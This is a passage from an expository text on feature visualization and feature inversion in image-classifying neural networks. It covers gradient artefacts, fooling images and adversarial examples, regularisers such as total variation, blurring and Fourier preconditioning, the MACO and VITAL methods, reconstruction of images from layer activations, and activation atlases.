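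Max-pooling leaves a less regular pattern because the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each neighbourhood. These patterns build up when the image stays in the same place at every step. Odena and colleagues found severe artefacts in DeepDream images made this way, and milder ones when the program shifted the image between steps.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. The share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, greatly reduced the fine detail. A 2026 comparison of heat map methods, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still cites pooling as the likely reason gradient methods do badly on convolutional networks. But pooling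 can't be the only source of fine-grained artefacts, because *DAVE* (2026) has to filter them out of the gradients of vision transformers, which have no max-pooling between their layers.

### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used "fooling images" to mean images that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. They maximised class probabilities in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, starting from the average training image with a little noise added. The search reached 99.99% confidence, but the images remained mostly unrecognisable.

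They also evolved images, a method that needs no gradient. Their program made random changes to an image and kept the result whenever it raised the network's confidence in some class. When the program changed pixels independently, the median confidence over all 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 classes it produced static that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. A second version could draw only regular patterns, and its median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. The median for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly was 86.7%.

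Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish". Nguyen and his co-authors attribute this to training, which teaches a classifier to tell classes apart but not to judge whether an image looks like a photograph. The set of images it assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the set of real examples. An orange shape on blue may be enough to separate starfish from the other 999 classes.

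Adversarial examples come from a similar search that starts from a photograph and tries to change it as little as possible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) states the problem as finding the smallest change r that makes the network f give a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single step, r = ε · sign(∂J/∂x), where J is the network's error on the correct label. As in the two-input unit's solution of (1, 1), every input moves as far as its limit allows. An ε of 0.007, about one brightness level, changed the label Inception V1 gave a photograph. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient but takes many steps and doesn't have to stay near a photograph, so it is likely to produce such patterns too.

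### Artefact or sensitivity?

Researchers interpret the noise in two ways. The first is that it is an artefact of strides and pooling, unrelated to what the network has learned. The untrained ResNet50 is good evidence for this, because its noise cannot come from learned features. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the fine detail from the gradient and found that the rest predicted the network's response to changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did. This test is limited, though, because the filtered gradient predicts no effect from a change made up entirely of the removed detail, and activation maximisation produces a lot of such detail.

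On the second reading, the noise shows what the network is sensitive to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the class. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A second network trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have carried information about the real classes. Removing such patterns from the training data made networks harder to fool but less accurate, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts.

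Training also affects the result of activation maximisation. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered to cause as many errors as possible, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) ran the search without a regulariser and found recognisable features in networks trained this way, but poor results in networks with standard training. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same contrast. Because the result depends on the training method, strides and pooling probably do not fully explain the noise.

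The two readings are compatible, and the noise in a given image is probably a mixture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The 2014 fooling images also point to a mixture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved patterned images for one ImageNet network, then showed them to a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave about 64% of the images the same label, compared with 0.1% expected by chance, so the networks share much of the sensitivity. Yet the original network was more confident in nearly all of these cases, which suggests that part of each pattern was specific to that network's weights.

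Running the finished image through the network confirms that it excites the unit, so even noise that comes from a checkerboard in the gradient is not a measurement error. Strides and pooling influence which of the many exciting images the search finds. There is good reason to steer the search away from noise when studying how the unit behaves on photographs, but not when studying attacks on the network. Steering also has a drawback if the faint patterns matter for photographs too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these patterns are entangled with features people can recognise, and *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* warns that cleaning up an image may suppress features the network has learned.

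## Which constraints make the image readable?

There are two common ways to steer the search away from noise. One is to subtract a regulariser R(x), a penalty on unlikely images, so that the search maximises

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The other is to take an ordinary gradient step and then clean up the image:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here r is an operation such as a slight blur. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used the second form because it also allows operations that don't correspond to any penalty.

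### Limits on pixel values

L2 decay shrinks every pixel value by the same fraction θ at each step, r(x) = (1 − θ)x. This has much the same effect as the penalty on squared length that Simonyan and colleagues used. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it shrinks fine and coarse patterns equally, so it leaves much of the noise.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a higher power:

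R(x) = (1/N) · Σₚ (‖xₚ‖ / B)^α

N is the number of pixels, ‖xₚ‖ is the length of pixel p's colour vector after subtracting the average colour, and B is a typical value of that length. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the exponent α to 6, so a pixel with twice the typical length receives 64 times the typical penalty, and one with half the typical length receives 1/64 of it. With α = 2, the factors would be 4 and 1/4. The higher exponent penalises mainly extreme pixels and has little effect on ordinary ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi also capped the length at 2B, but with the cap alone, pixels tended to saturate.

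The penalty's exponent can change the pattern as well as the brightness. For the earlier unit with weights 3 and 4, the best input was (3, 4) under a penalty of half the squared length. Under a penalty of (x₁⁶ + x₂⁶)/6, it is about (1.25, 1.32), which makes the two weights look nearly equal.

Even with these limits, almost every pixel has some gradient, so a faint pattern fills the background. Yosinski and his co-authors therefore also tried clipping, which sets pixels to zero if they are weak or contribute little to the activation. They generated images with 300 random combinations of decay, blur and clipping, and kept four of the combinations after looking at the results. One produces smooth, dense images and another only sparse outlines. Since they chose the settings for readability, a readable image of a gorilla is weak evidence that the unit needs everything in the image.

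### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Total variation targets noise more directly. In its simplest form it adds up the differences between all horizontal and vertical neighbours, each raised to a power β:

TV(x) = Σ |x(v, u+1) − x(v, u)|^β + Σ |x(v+1, u) − x(v, u)|^β

where v is the row and u the column. A grey-scale image of 4 × 4 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, has 24 pairs of neighbours. In a checkerboard every pair differs by 1. If the left half is black and the right half white, only the four pairs that cross the middle differ.

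| Pattern | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 24 | 24 |
| Black and white columns, each one pixel wide | 12 | 12 |
| One sharp edge | 4 | 4 |
| The same edge as a gradual ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 4 | 1.33 |
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 |

The checkerboard's penalty is six times the edge's. At 224 × 224 pixels it is 446 times as large, so a penalty strong enough to remove the checkerboard can leave a large outline nearly intact. But the penalty depends only on pixel differences, so it also falls heavily on fur, grass or a distant zebra's stripes. Even the single edge has a higher penalty than plain grey, and with β = 1, halving its contrast halves the penalty. An edge therefore survives only if it raises the activation enough to outweigh its penalty.

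With β = 1, a sharp edge and a ramp receive the same penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose version combines the horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel, found that this setting produced isolated spikes. A change confined to a tiny spot adds little penalty because the spot has a short boundary. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the image blurrier, which is consistent with the last column of the table. They used β = 2 in most of their experiments.

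### Blurring

A blur also suppresses fine detail, and its effect is easiest to describe with the Fourier transform. This transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how often it repeats), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the magnitude of a wave with f cycles per pixel by about

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

After one Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel, one-pixel columns that alternate between black and white keep only about 1% of their contrast, while a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 98%. L2 decay shrinks all frequencies by the same factor. A blur is thus a kind of decay that acts more strongly on high frequencies, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

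Blurring softens sharp edges because it removes the high frequencies they contain. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found that total variation kept edges that a blur lost. However, a blur worked just as well if they reduced its width during the search and shifted the image at random. Strong smoothing at the start helped the search find a coherent overall layout, and weaker smoothing later let it add detail.

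Mike Tyka used a bilateral filter in 2016 to protect edges. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weight of pixel q in the average for pixel p is

exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ² − ‖xₚ − x_q‖² / 2σ꜀²)

The first term is the distance between the pixels and the second is the difference between their colours. Pixels across an edge differ in colour, so they get little weight and the edge stays sharp. For the same reason, the filter removes faint noise but can preserve a high-contrast checkerboard.

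### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Transformation robustness needs no penalty on the pixels. The search maximises the average activation over random transformations τ of the image:

E_τ[a(τ(x))]

In practice the program applies one random transformation to the image at each step and computes the gradient through it. The most common transformation is a random shift, called jitter.

A row of eight pixels shows why this works. Suppose a unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1, and ignore the ReLU. The image that matches the weights gives an activation of 8, but shifting it by one pixel, with wrap-around, gives −8, so the average is zero. If the weights are instead four +1s followed by four −1s, the matching image gives 8 before the shift and 4 after it, so the average is 6. Shifts therefore remove patterns that depend on exact alignment and keep broad ones. Rotation and scaling likewise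 remove patterns that depend on an exact angle or size, but they also hide such a preference when the unit really has one.

According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, jitter produces larger and crisper structures because it counteracts the coarse sampling in a network's early layers. Nguyen and colleagues agree that it sharpens the image, although they saw no clear gain from adding it to their version of total variation. Jitter didn't fix unnatural colours or repeated fragments, so an image for the class "beacon" would still contain many pieces of lighthouse.

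One way to reduce repeated objects in the image is to produce a blurry object first, then sharpen it with more optimisation steps at the centre than at the edges. With this method, the image for "milk can" showed one can in the middle. ImageNet photographs often have this layout, but here it comes partly from the method, so the image can't show that the unit responds more strongly to one object than to several.

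### Patches from real photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, tried to correct the colours. They showed that very differently coloured versions of an image could have almost the same activations, differing by less than 1%, in the last convolutional stage of their network. The search therefore has little reason to choose natural colours. Their remedy adds a penalty on the distance between each patch of the image and the most similar patch in a database of photographs:

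R(x) = Σₚ ‖x̃ₚ − d̃ₚ‖²

Here x̃ₚ is a patch of the image and d̃ₚ is its nearest match, both corrected for overall brightness and contrast. The program alternates between finding the matches and changing the image.

When Wei and his co-authors rebuilt 100 ImageNet photographs from their activations, the relative distance to the original pixels was 0.32 with this penalty. Without it, the distance was 0.51 from a random start and 0.45 from a start based on the same database. For class images, which have no original to compare with, they took the patches from photographs of the class itself. The orange colour in an image of an orange is therefore weak evidence about the network, because it may come from the database.

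### Changing the steps instead of the goal

In 2015 Audun Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. Fine patterns then grow slowly, but they can still appear if the gradient reinforces them over many steps. Optimisation researchers call this preconditioning. It changes the path of the search but not the quantity the search maximises.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert built their method in *Feature Visualization* on this idea. Their program stores the image as a set of Fourier coefficients z, one for each wave, and adjusts these instead of the pixels:

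x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ turns waves into pixels, and w multiplies each coefficient by a factor that falls with frequency, roughly 1/f. This factor enters once in the gradient for z and again when the program turns z back into an image. With plain gradient ascent, a step therefore changes the wave of frequency f by

Δx_f = η · w_f² · g_f

where g_f is that wave's share of the ordinary input gradient. If both waves have the same gradient, one with 100 cycles across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than one with a single cycle. The optimiser Adam, which adjusts each coefficient's step to the recent size of its gradient, roughly cancels one of the two factors and leaves a ratio of about 100.

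The choice of 1/f is based on photographs, which contain much more energy in broad patterns than in fine ones. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that this also explains why raw gradients are very noisy. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest frequencies averaged only 5.4. To use both groups, later layers may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters, which would make backpropagation magnify fine detail.

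Colours need a similar correction because red, green and blue usually rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and his co-authors measured the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training images and used the Cholesky decomposition to factor it as Σ = LLᵀ. The program adjusts three uncorrelated values c for each pixel and computes the colour as Lc. In plain gradient ascent, this multiplies the colour gradient by Σ, so colour changes that are common in photographs become larger.

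Any image can still be written in the new coordinates, and its activation is unchanged. But a deep network has many local maxima, and different steps can lead to different maxima. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the searches had not converged, but preconditioning reduced fine patterns even without other constraints. Because the search stops before it converges, the choice of coordinates affects which image it produces.

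For most images in the article, the program made 2,560 steps in these coordinates, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it transformed the image as follows before computing the activation:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the border.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a random factor from the list 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025, 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
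5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Researchers still use these techniques, often on directions in a layer instead of single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network finds in a layer's activations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises Fourier coefficients with Adam for 2,048 steps to visualise the same kind of feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies total variation and random transformations to the compressed images inside a diffusion model.

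### MACO: fixed magnitudes

The 2017 recipe worked well on Inception V1 but gave poor images for deeper networks and vision transformers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that no number of added transformations solved the problem. They averaged the Fourier magnitudes of 10 images for each of the 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer and found far more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They argue that giving low frequencies more weight only delays the noise, which eventually appears in very deep networks.

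Their method, MACO, removes that possibility. It writes each Fourier coefficient as a magnitude r and a phase φ, fixes r, and optimises only φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}), where r is the average of |F(x)| over natural images

The program computes r once from a collection such as ImageNet and can use it for any unit. Fel and his co-authors chose to leave the phase free because psychophysical experiments show that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. At each of 256 steps, the program adds a little random noise and takes a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

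Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values and, if the image wraps round at its borders, the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. In this formula, an L2 penalty and total variation with β = 2 would therefore be constant and have no effect. But the constraint applies to the image as a whole, so fine detail can still collect in one region if another is smooth. MACO also can't reproduce some real patterns, such as regular stripes, because a photograph of them has most of its energy in a few waves.

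Fel and his co-authors made images for 500 ImageNet classes and scored them in three ways. The plausibility score is the distance from an image to the nearest photograph of its class, measured in the network's own intermediate layers. The FID score compares the whole set of images with a set of photographs, using the last layer of another network, Inception v3. The transferability score is how often six other classifiers gave an image the intended label. The table gives results for a vision transformer (ViT) and a deep convolutional network (ResNetV2). For transferability, it includes only one of the other classifiers, VGG16.

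| Score | ViT, MACO | ViT, 2017 recipe | ResNetV2, MACO | ResNetV2, 2017 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,248 | 1,837 |
| FID (lower is better) | 241.7 | 257.8 | 312.7 | 318.2 |
| Accuracy of VGG16 (higher is better) | 50% | 30% | 90% | 20% |

The gain in FID is small, and fixing the magnitudes doesn't produce it alone. In a test on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, MACO without cropping and noise had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 312.5 without its transformations. With transformations, MACO scored about 210 and the Fourier method 259. Cropping and noise also lowered MACO's average logit from 11.7 to about 5, so the more natural images activated the unit less.

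An image does better on all three scores if it resembles a photograph or if other classifiers recognise it. A photograph of the class would therefore do very well and reveal nothing new about the network. Fel and colleagues accept that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a network's mistaken associations may require images that depart from natural magnitudes. The scores also cover only class outputs, not units inside the network. MACO has nevertheless become a standard component. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to picture the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

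### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO's images still contained repeated patterns and irrelevant features. Their method, VITAL, looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that produces a high activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

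The comparison works separately for each channel:

1. Sort the channel's activations over all positions, for each reference image.
2. Average the sorted lists.
3. Give the largest average value to the position where the synthetic image has its largest activation, the second largest to the next, and so on.
4. Change the image to reduce the mean squared difference between its activations and these targets.

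For example, if a channel has the activations (3, 0, 5, 1) at four positions and the averaged list is (0, 0, 2, 4), the targets are (2, 0, 4, 0) and the mean squared difference is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If a channel is usually strong in only one place in the photographs, an image with ten copies of the pattern has a high loss. But the method does not constrain where the strong activations are. Görgün and her co-authors link this loss of local detail to failures such as a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure. Complex scenes, such as an ambulance, also come out poorly.

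A patch that excites a bird's-beak unit may also contain grass, and matching all the patch's activations would reproduce the grass. For inner units, VITAL therefore uses relevance propagation to compute each activation's relevance to the unit, and multiplies the activation by that value before comparing the distributions. This step depends on how specific the relevance values are to the unit. Sixt and colleagues had found that the values from many relevance rules largely do not depend on the later layers, so irrelevant features could reappear in the image.

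ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the 2017 recipe. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. People in the user study also rated VITAL's images higher. On another network, DenseNet121, MACO's images had a lower accuracy than the 2017 recipe's, at 9.2% compared with 15.5%.

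These results are less surprising given how VITAL makes a class image. The standard version uses the class only to choose the reference photographs, and its loss doesn't include the logit. The image shows what these photographs have in common in the network's layers, which may include much that the logit doesn't depend on. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the references, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3%. When they weighted the activations by relevance for the mushroom class "agaric", the image showed only the cap and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

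The results for 90 units inside ResNet50 are more modest. In comparisons with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most, a VITAL image produced the higher activation about 56% of the time, and a MACO image only about 26% of the time. With strong enough constraints, an image from activation maximisation can therefore excite a unit less than one of these photographs does.

### From no constraint to dataset examples

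Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on a spectrum, from unconstrained search through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned models of images to dataset examples, where the only possible images are real ones. VITAL belongs near the dataset end, although it uses no model that generates images.

Without constraints, the image may excite the unit with patterns that no photograph contains, which makes it irrelevant in practice. At the other extreme, every image is realistic, but the cause of the activation is hard to separate from what usually accompanies it, as with the grass and the objects in front of it in Zeiler and Fergus's nine patches. A constraint derived from photographs can cause the same confusion in a synthetic image.

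Weaker constraints can help separate the two. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 method to directions that represent concepts such as "boat". Images for directions learned from whole photographs showed more water than those for directions learned from outlined objects. The search used no photographs of boats, so the water is evidence about the direction itself.

A strong constraint can also stop the search from exciting the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares several methods on features of the vision transformer DINOv3. For one feature, most methods reached an activation of about 15, but a method that could only change the words of a text prompt for an image generator reached 1.4. It is therefore useful to report the finished image's activation next to those of the photographs that excite the unit most, and to make several images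 with different constraints. Yosinski and his co-authors advise looking at all four of their settings together, since each brings out different aspects of what excites the unit.

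## How is an input rebuilt from a layer's activations?

Input reconstruction, also called feature inversion, searches for an image x whose activations in a layer match Φ(x₀), the activations that a photograph x₀ produces there. The search usually starts from random noise. Activation maximisation has no target to match, so it raises a unit's activation as high as the constraints allow.

The original photograph would match the layer's activations perfectly, so reconstructions are interesting for how they differ from it. Images that differ only in ways the layer discards produce the same activations, and the search may return any of them. Researchers therefore use reconstructions to find out which inputs the layer maps to the same activations.

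Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimised a distance between activations plus two regularisers. Apart from a constant that scales the image, they minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

where R₁ penalises extreme pixel values and R₂ is total variation. Dividing by ‖Φ(x₀)‖² puts all layers on the same scale. The first term is 0 for an exact match and 1 for an image that leaves the whole layer silent. If the target activations are (3, 4) and the image produces (3, 3), it is 1/25, or 0.04.

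The search adjusts the input by gradient descent. Each activation's gradient is weighted by how far the activation is from its target, so a step raises activations that are too low and lowers those that are too high.

### A layer that outputs only a sum

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs only their sum. If the output is 4, the input could have been (4, 0), (2, 2) or (100, −96). Adding any amount to x₁ and subtracting it from x₂ leaves the output unchanged. The directions in which the input can move without changing the output form the layer's null space.

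Every input that fits has the form (2 + t, 2 − t). A penalty on size, x₁² + x₂², equals 8 + 2t², and a penalty on roughness, (x₁ − x₂)², equals 4t². Both are smallest at t = 0, so with either penalty the search returns (2, 2), even if the true input was (4, 0). In that case the reconstruction matches the layer's output exactly but both values are wrong, because the layer discards the difference between x₁ and x₂ and the regulariser sets it to zero.

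Removing the penalty doesn't recover the missing information. Gradient descent on (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² always changes both inputs by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. A search that begins at (1, 0) ends at (2.5, 1.5), and one that begins at (0, 3) ends at (0.5, 3.5). In an image, any part of the starting noise that the layer is insensitive to would remain.

A strong penalty also makes the reconstruction match the target activation less closely. Minimising (x₁ + x₂ − 4)²/16 + λ(x₁² + x₂²), where the target sum is 4, sets both inputs to 2/(1 + 8λ). With λ = 0.01 they are about 1.85 and add up to 3.70, and with λ = 0.125 they are 1 and add up to 2.

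Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a close copy of AlexNet that turns 154,587 input numbers into 1,000 outputs. If this network were linear, its null space would have at least 153,587 dimensions. It isn't linear, so it has no single null space, but its ReLUs also discard the size of negative sums.

### What each layer kept

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from each layer's activations, using three strengths of total variation penalty. Each error below is the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' activations. The descriptions are of reconstructions made with the penalty strength they judged best for each layer.

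| Layer | Error, weak penalty | Error, penalty 100 times stronger | What the reconstruction looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 40.8% | Almost a copy of the photograph |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 25.6% | Faithful, but fuzzier |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 25.7% | Still recognisably the same scene, fuzzier again |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 18.6% | Parts similar to those in the photograph, but not identical |
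| Second fully connected | 12.8% | 17.1% | Copies of the object or its parts at several positions and sizes |
| Last (class scores) | 5.3% | 8.5% | Similar copies; some elements of the photograph remain |

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below, so the layer has no grid of positions. Reconstructions from this stage no longer keep the photograph's layout intact.

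The last layer has the lowest error, although its reconstructions look least like the photographs. The error measures only how well the activations match, and the layer's 1,000 activations are relatively easy to match by adjusting more than 150,000 values in the image. With a much weaker penalty, the search matched the deep layers' activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. Much of the images' readability therefore comes from the penalty, whose strength the researchers chose partly by eye.

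They also reconstructed the same photograph from several random starts. In their later paper, four reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 showed the bird's legs in different positions. A monkey's eye reconstructed from a fully connected layer was about 20% larger than in the photograph. Reconstructions of an abstract picture kept its texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time.

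Such differences could also arise if some searches had failed. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi made 24 reconstructions of each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest penalty, the errors for a given photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the different images matched about equally well. With a suitable penalty, AlexNet in most cases also assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions to the same class as the original. The range of images that produce similar activations in a layer is probably wider than these examples, because the penalty excludes many images that would match just as well.

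The same method can rebuild an image from part of a layer. AlexNet's early channels form two groups that process the image separately. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mostly fine differences in brightness. The groups developed this difference without being explicitly trained to do so.

### Networks trained to invert a layer

Instead of running a search for every photograph, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, recorded a layer's activations, and trained the second network f to minimise the average of

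‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

An inversion network is trained by comparing pixels, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search compares activations. After training, a reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the search. However, each layer needs its own inversion network, which took 15 to 60 passes through the training set to train. The method doesn't need the original network's gradient, so it also works on image descriptions that have no gradient.

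When several images produce the same activations, the network can't know which one it should return. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all of them, weighted by how common each is:

f(φ) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ]

In the earlier example, suppose that the training inputs with a sum of 4 are (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. Guessing (4, 0) gives a squared error of 0 or 32, an average of 16. Guessing (2, 2) always gives 8, so the network learns to return (2, 2), which was never a training input. If the training inputs with this sum were always (4, 0), the network would return (4, 0) with no error, although the layer's output would still contain only the sum.

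Details that vary between the possible images therefore average out into blur, while details they share stay sharp. The blur helps show which details the layer's activations don't determine. But Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that an average may be less informative than a set of separate reconstructions for seeing which images a layer confuses. For example, a blurred leg doesn't show which positions the leg could have had.

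The learned network also fills in information missing from the layer's activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained some networks to produce colour images from older, hand-designed features that contained no colour, because they had computed them from grey-scale copies. The networks still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly because they had learned which colours usually go with such shapes, but they left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour.

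For AlexNet there is better evidence that the colour comes from the layer. The researchers recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, and found that they could recover the new colour from the class scores alone. The typical colours of apples could not explain a blue apple in the reconstruction. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, so most of the information was in the scores of classes the network had not predicted.

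Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough positions from every layer, which seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier results, where images from the deepest layers were sharper but had lost both. This is probably because Mahendran and Vedaldi's search allows a small mismatch in activations. Wei and colleagues had found that recolouring an image could change a late layer's activations by less than 1%, which is too little for an imperfect search to detect reliably, but a trained network can learn to use such small differences. Colour can therefore be recovered from the layer, but the reconstruction doesn't show that later layers use it.

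In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to newer vision transformers. They compared SigLIP, which was trained only to match images with text, with SigLIP2, which was also trained to caption images and predict hidden parts of them. They trained each inversion network on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP2's reconstructions were closer to the originals at all four image sizes tested.

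Both models' inversion networks had the same design and training photographs, so the difference probably comes from the models' features and not from what the inversion networks had learned about images. The training objective is a less certain cause, because SigLIP learned from English text and SigLIP2 from many languages. SigLIP2's features may also be easier for a relatively small inversion network to decode, even if both models keep the same information.

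### One image from many activations

In the null-space example, many inputs produce the same output. Many different activations can also be inverted to nearly the same input, as Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) found in *Readout Representation* by adding random noise to a layer's activations before inverting them. They tested 64 ImageNet photographs on several vision models. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, they could still reconstruct the photograph accurately when the correlation between the noisy and original activations was only 0.3.

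A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer outputs its single input twice, so an input of 4 gives (4, 4). If noise changes this to (5, 3), no input fits exactly, and the closest match is still 4. The part of the noise that no input could produce has no effect on the result of the search. Onoo and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to redundancy in the layers.

A clear reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the target activations were accurate, or that any real image produces them. It is safer to report how closely the finished image's activations match the target.

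### Caricatures

A caricature exaggerates whatever a layer already responds to in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from the photograph itself and maximise, minus the usual penalties,

Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(x) / Σᵢ wᵢ², where wᵢ = max(0, aᵢ(x₀))

The value is 1 at the start and 2 if every active unit doubles its activation. If three units begin at 4, 1 and 0, the first has four times the weight of the second, and the third has no weight. These weights stay fixed at the photograph's values in a caricature, but change along with the image in DeepDream, which maximises the sum of squared activations.

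For a photograph of a red fox, the first layers of the VGG-M network only strengthened the colours. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long, straight structures, the fourth exaggerated round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background, where the photograph had none. These results show which combinations of patterns a layer responds to, but only for patterns that the photograph already suggests.

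### Activation atlases

Reconstructions and caricatures describe one photograph at a time. To give an overview of a whole layer, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built a map of Inception V1's activations:

1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Use a layout program such as UMAP or t-SNE to place these lists of numbers on a plane, with similar ones close together.
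3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average and put it in its cell.

For the last step, they don't minimise a distance. If h is the image's list of activations and v the cell's average, they maximise

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

where the cosine measures how closely h and v point in the same direction. For v = (3, 4), the activations (10, 0) have a larger product h · v than (3, 4) does, 30 compared with 25. With n = 1, the cosine lowers the first value to 18 and leaves the second at 25, so the search prefers the right proportions to sheer strength.

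Each cell is also labelled with the class whose logit its activations raise most, according to the gradient. In an early layer, the atlas showed textures and simple patterns. A middle layer had regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. The final layers were closer to the output classes. For example, sand and water were separate in the middle layer, but a single cell in a later layer combined them and supported the class "sandbar".

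The researchers also used the atlas to find possible classification errors, which they then tested. One pattern that separated "great white shark" from "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a "great white shark". They tried ten such patches for each of several pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended class in about two out of five images. The researchers compared them with patches of random noise to check that covering part of the image was not the cause. But they had picked the examples by hand, and not every comparison yielded a patch that worked.

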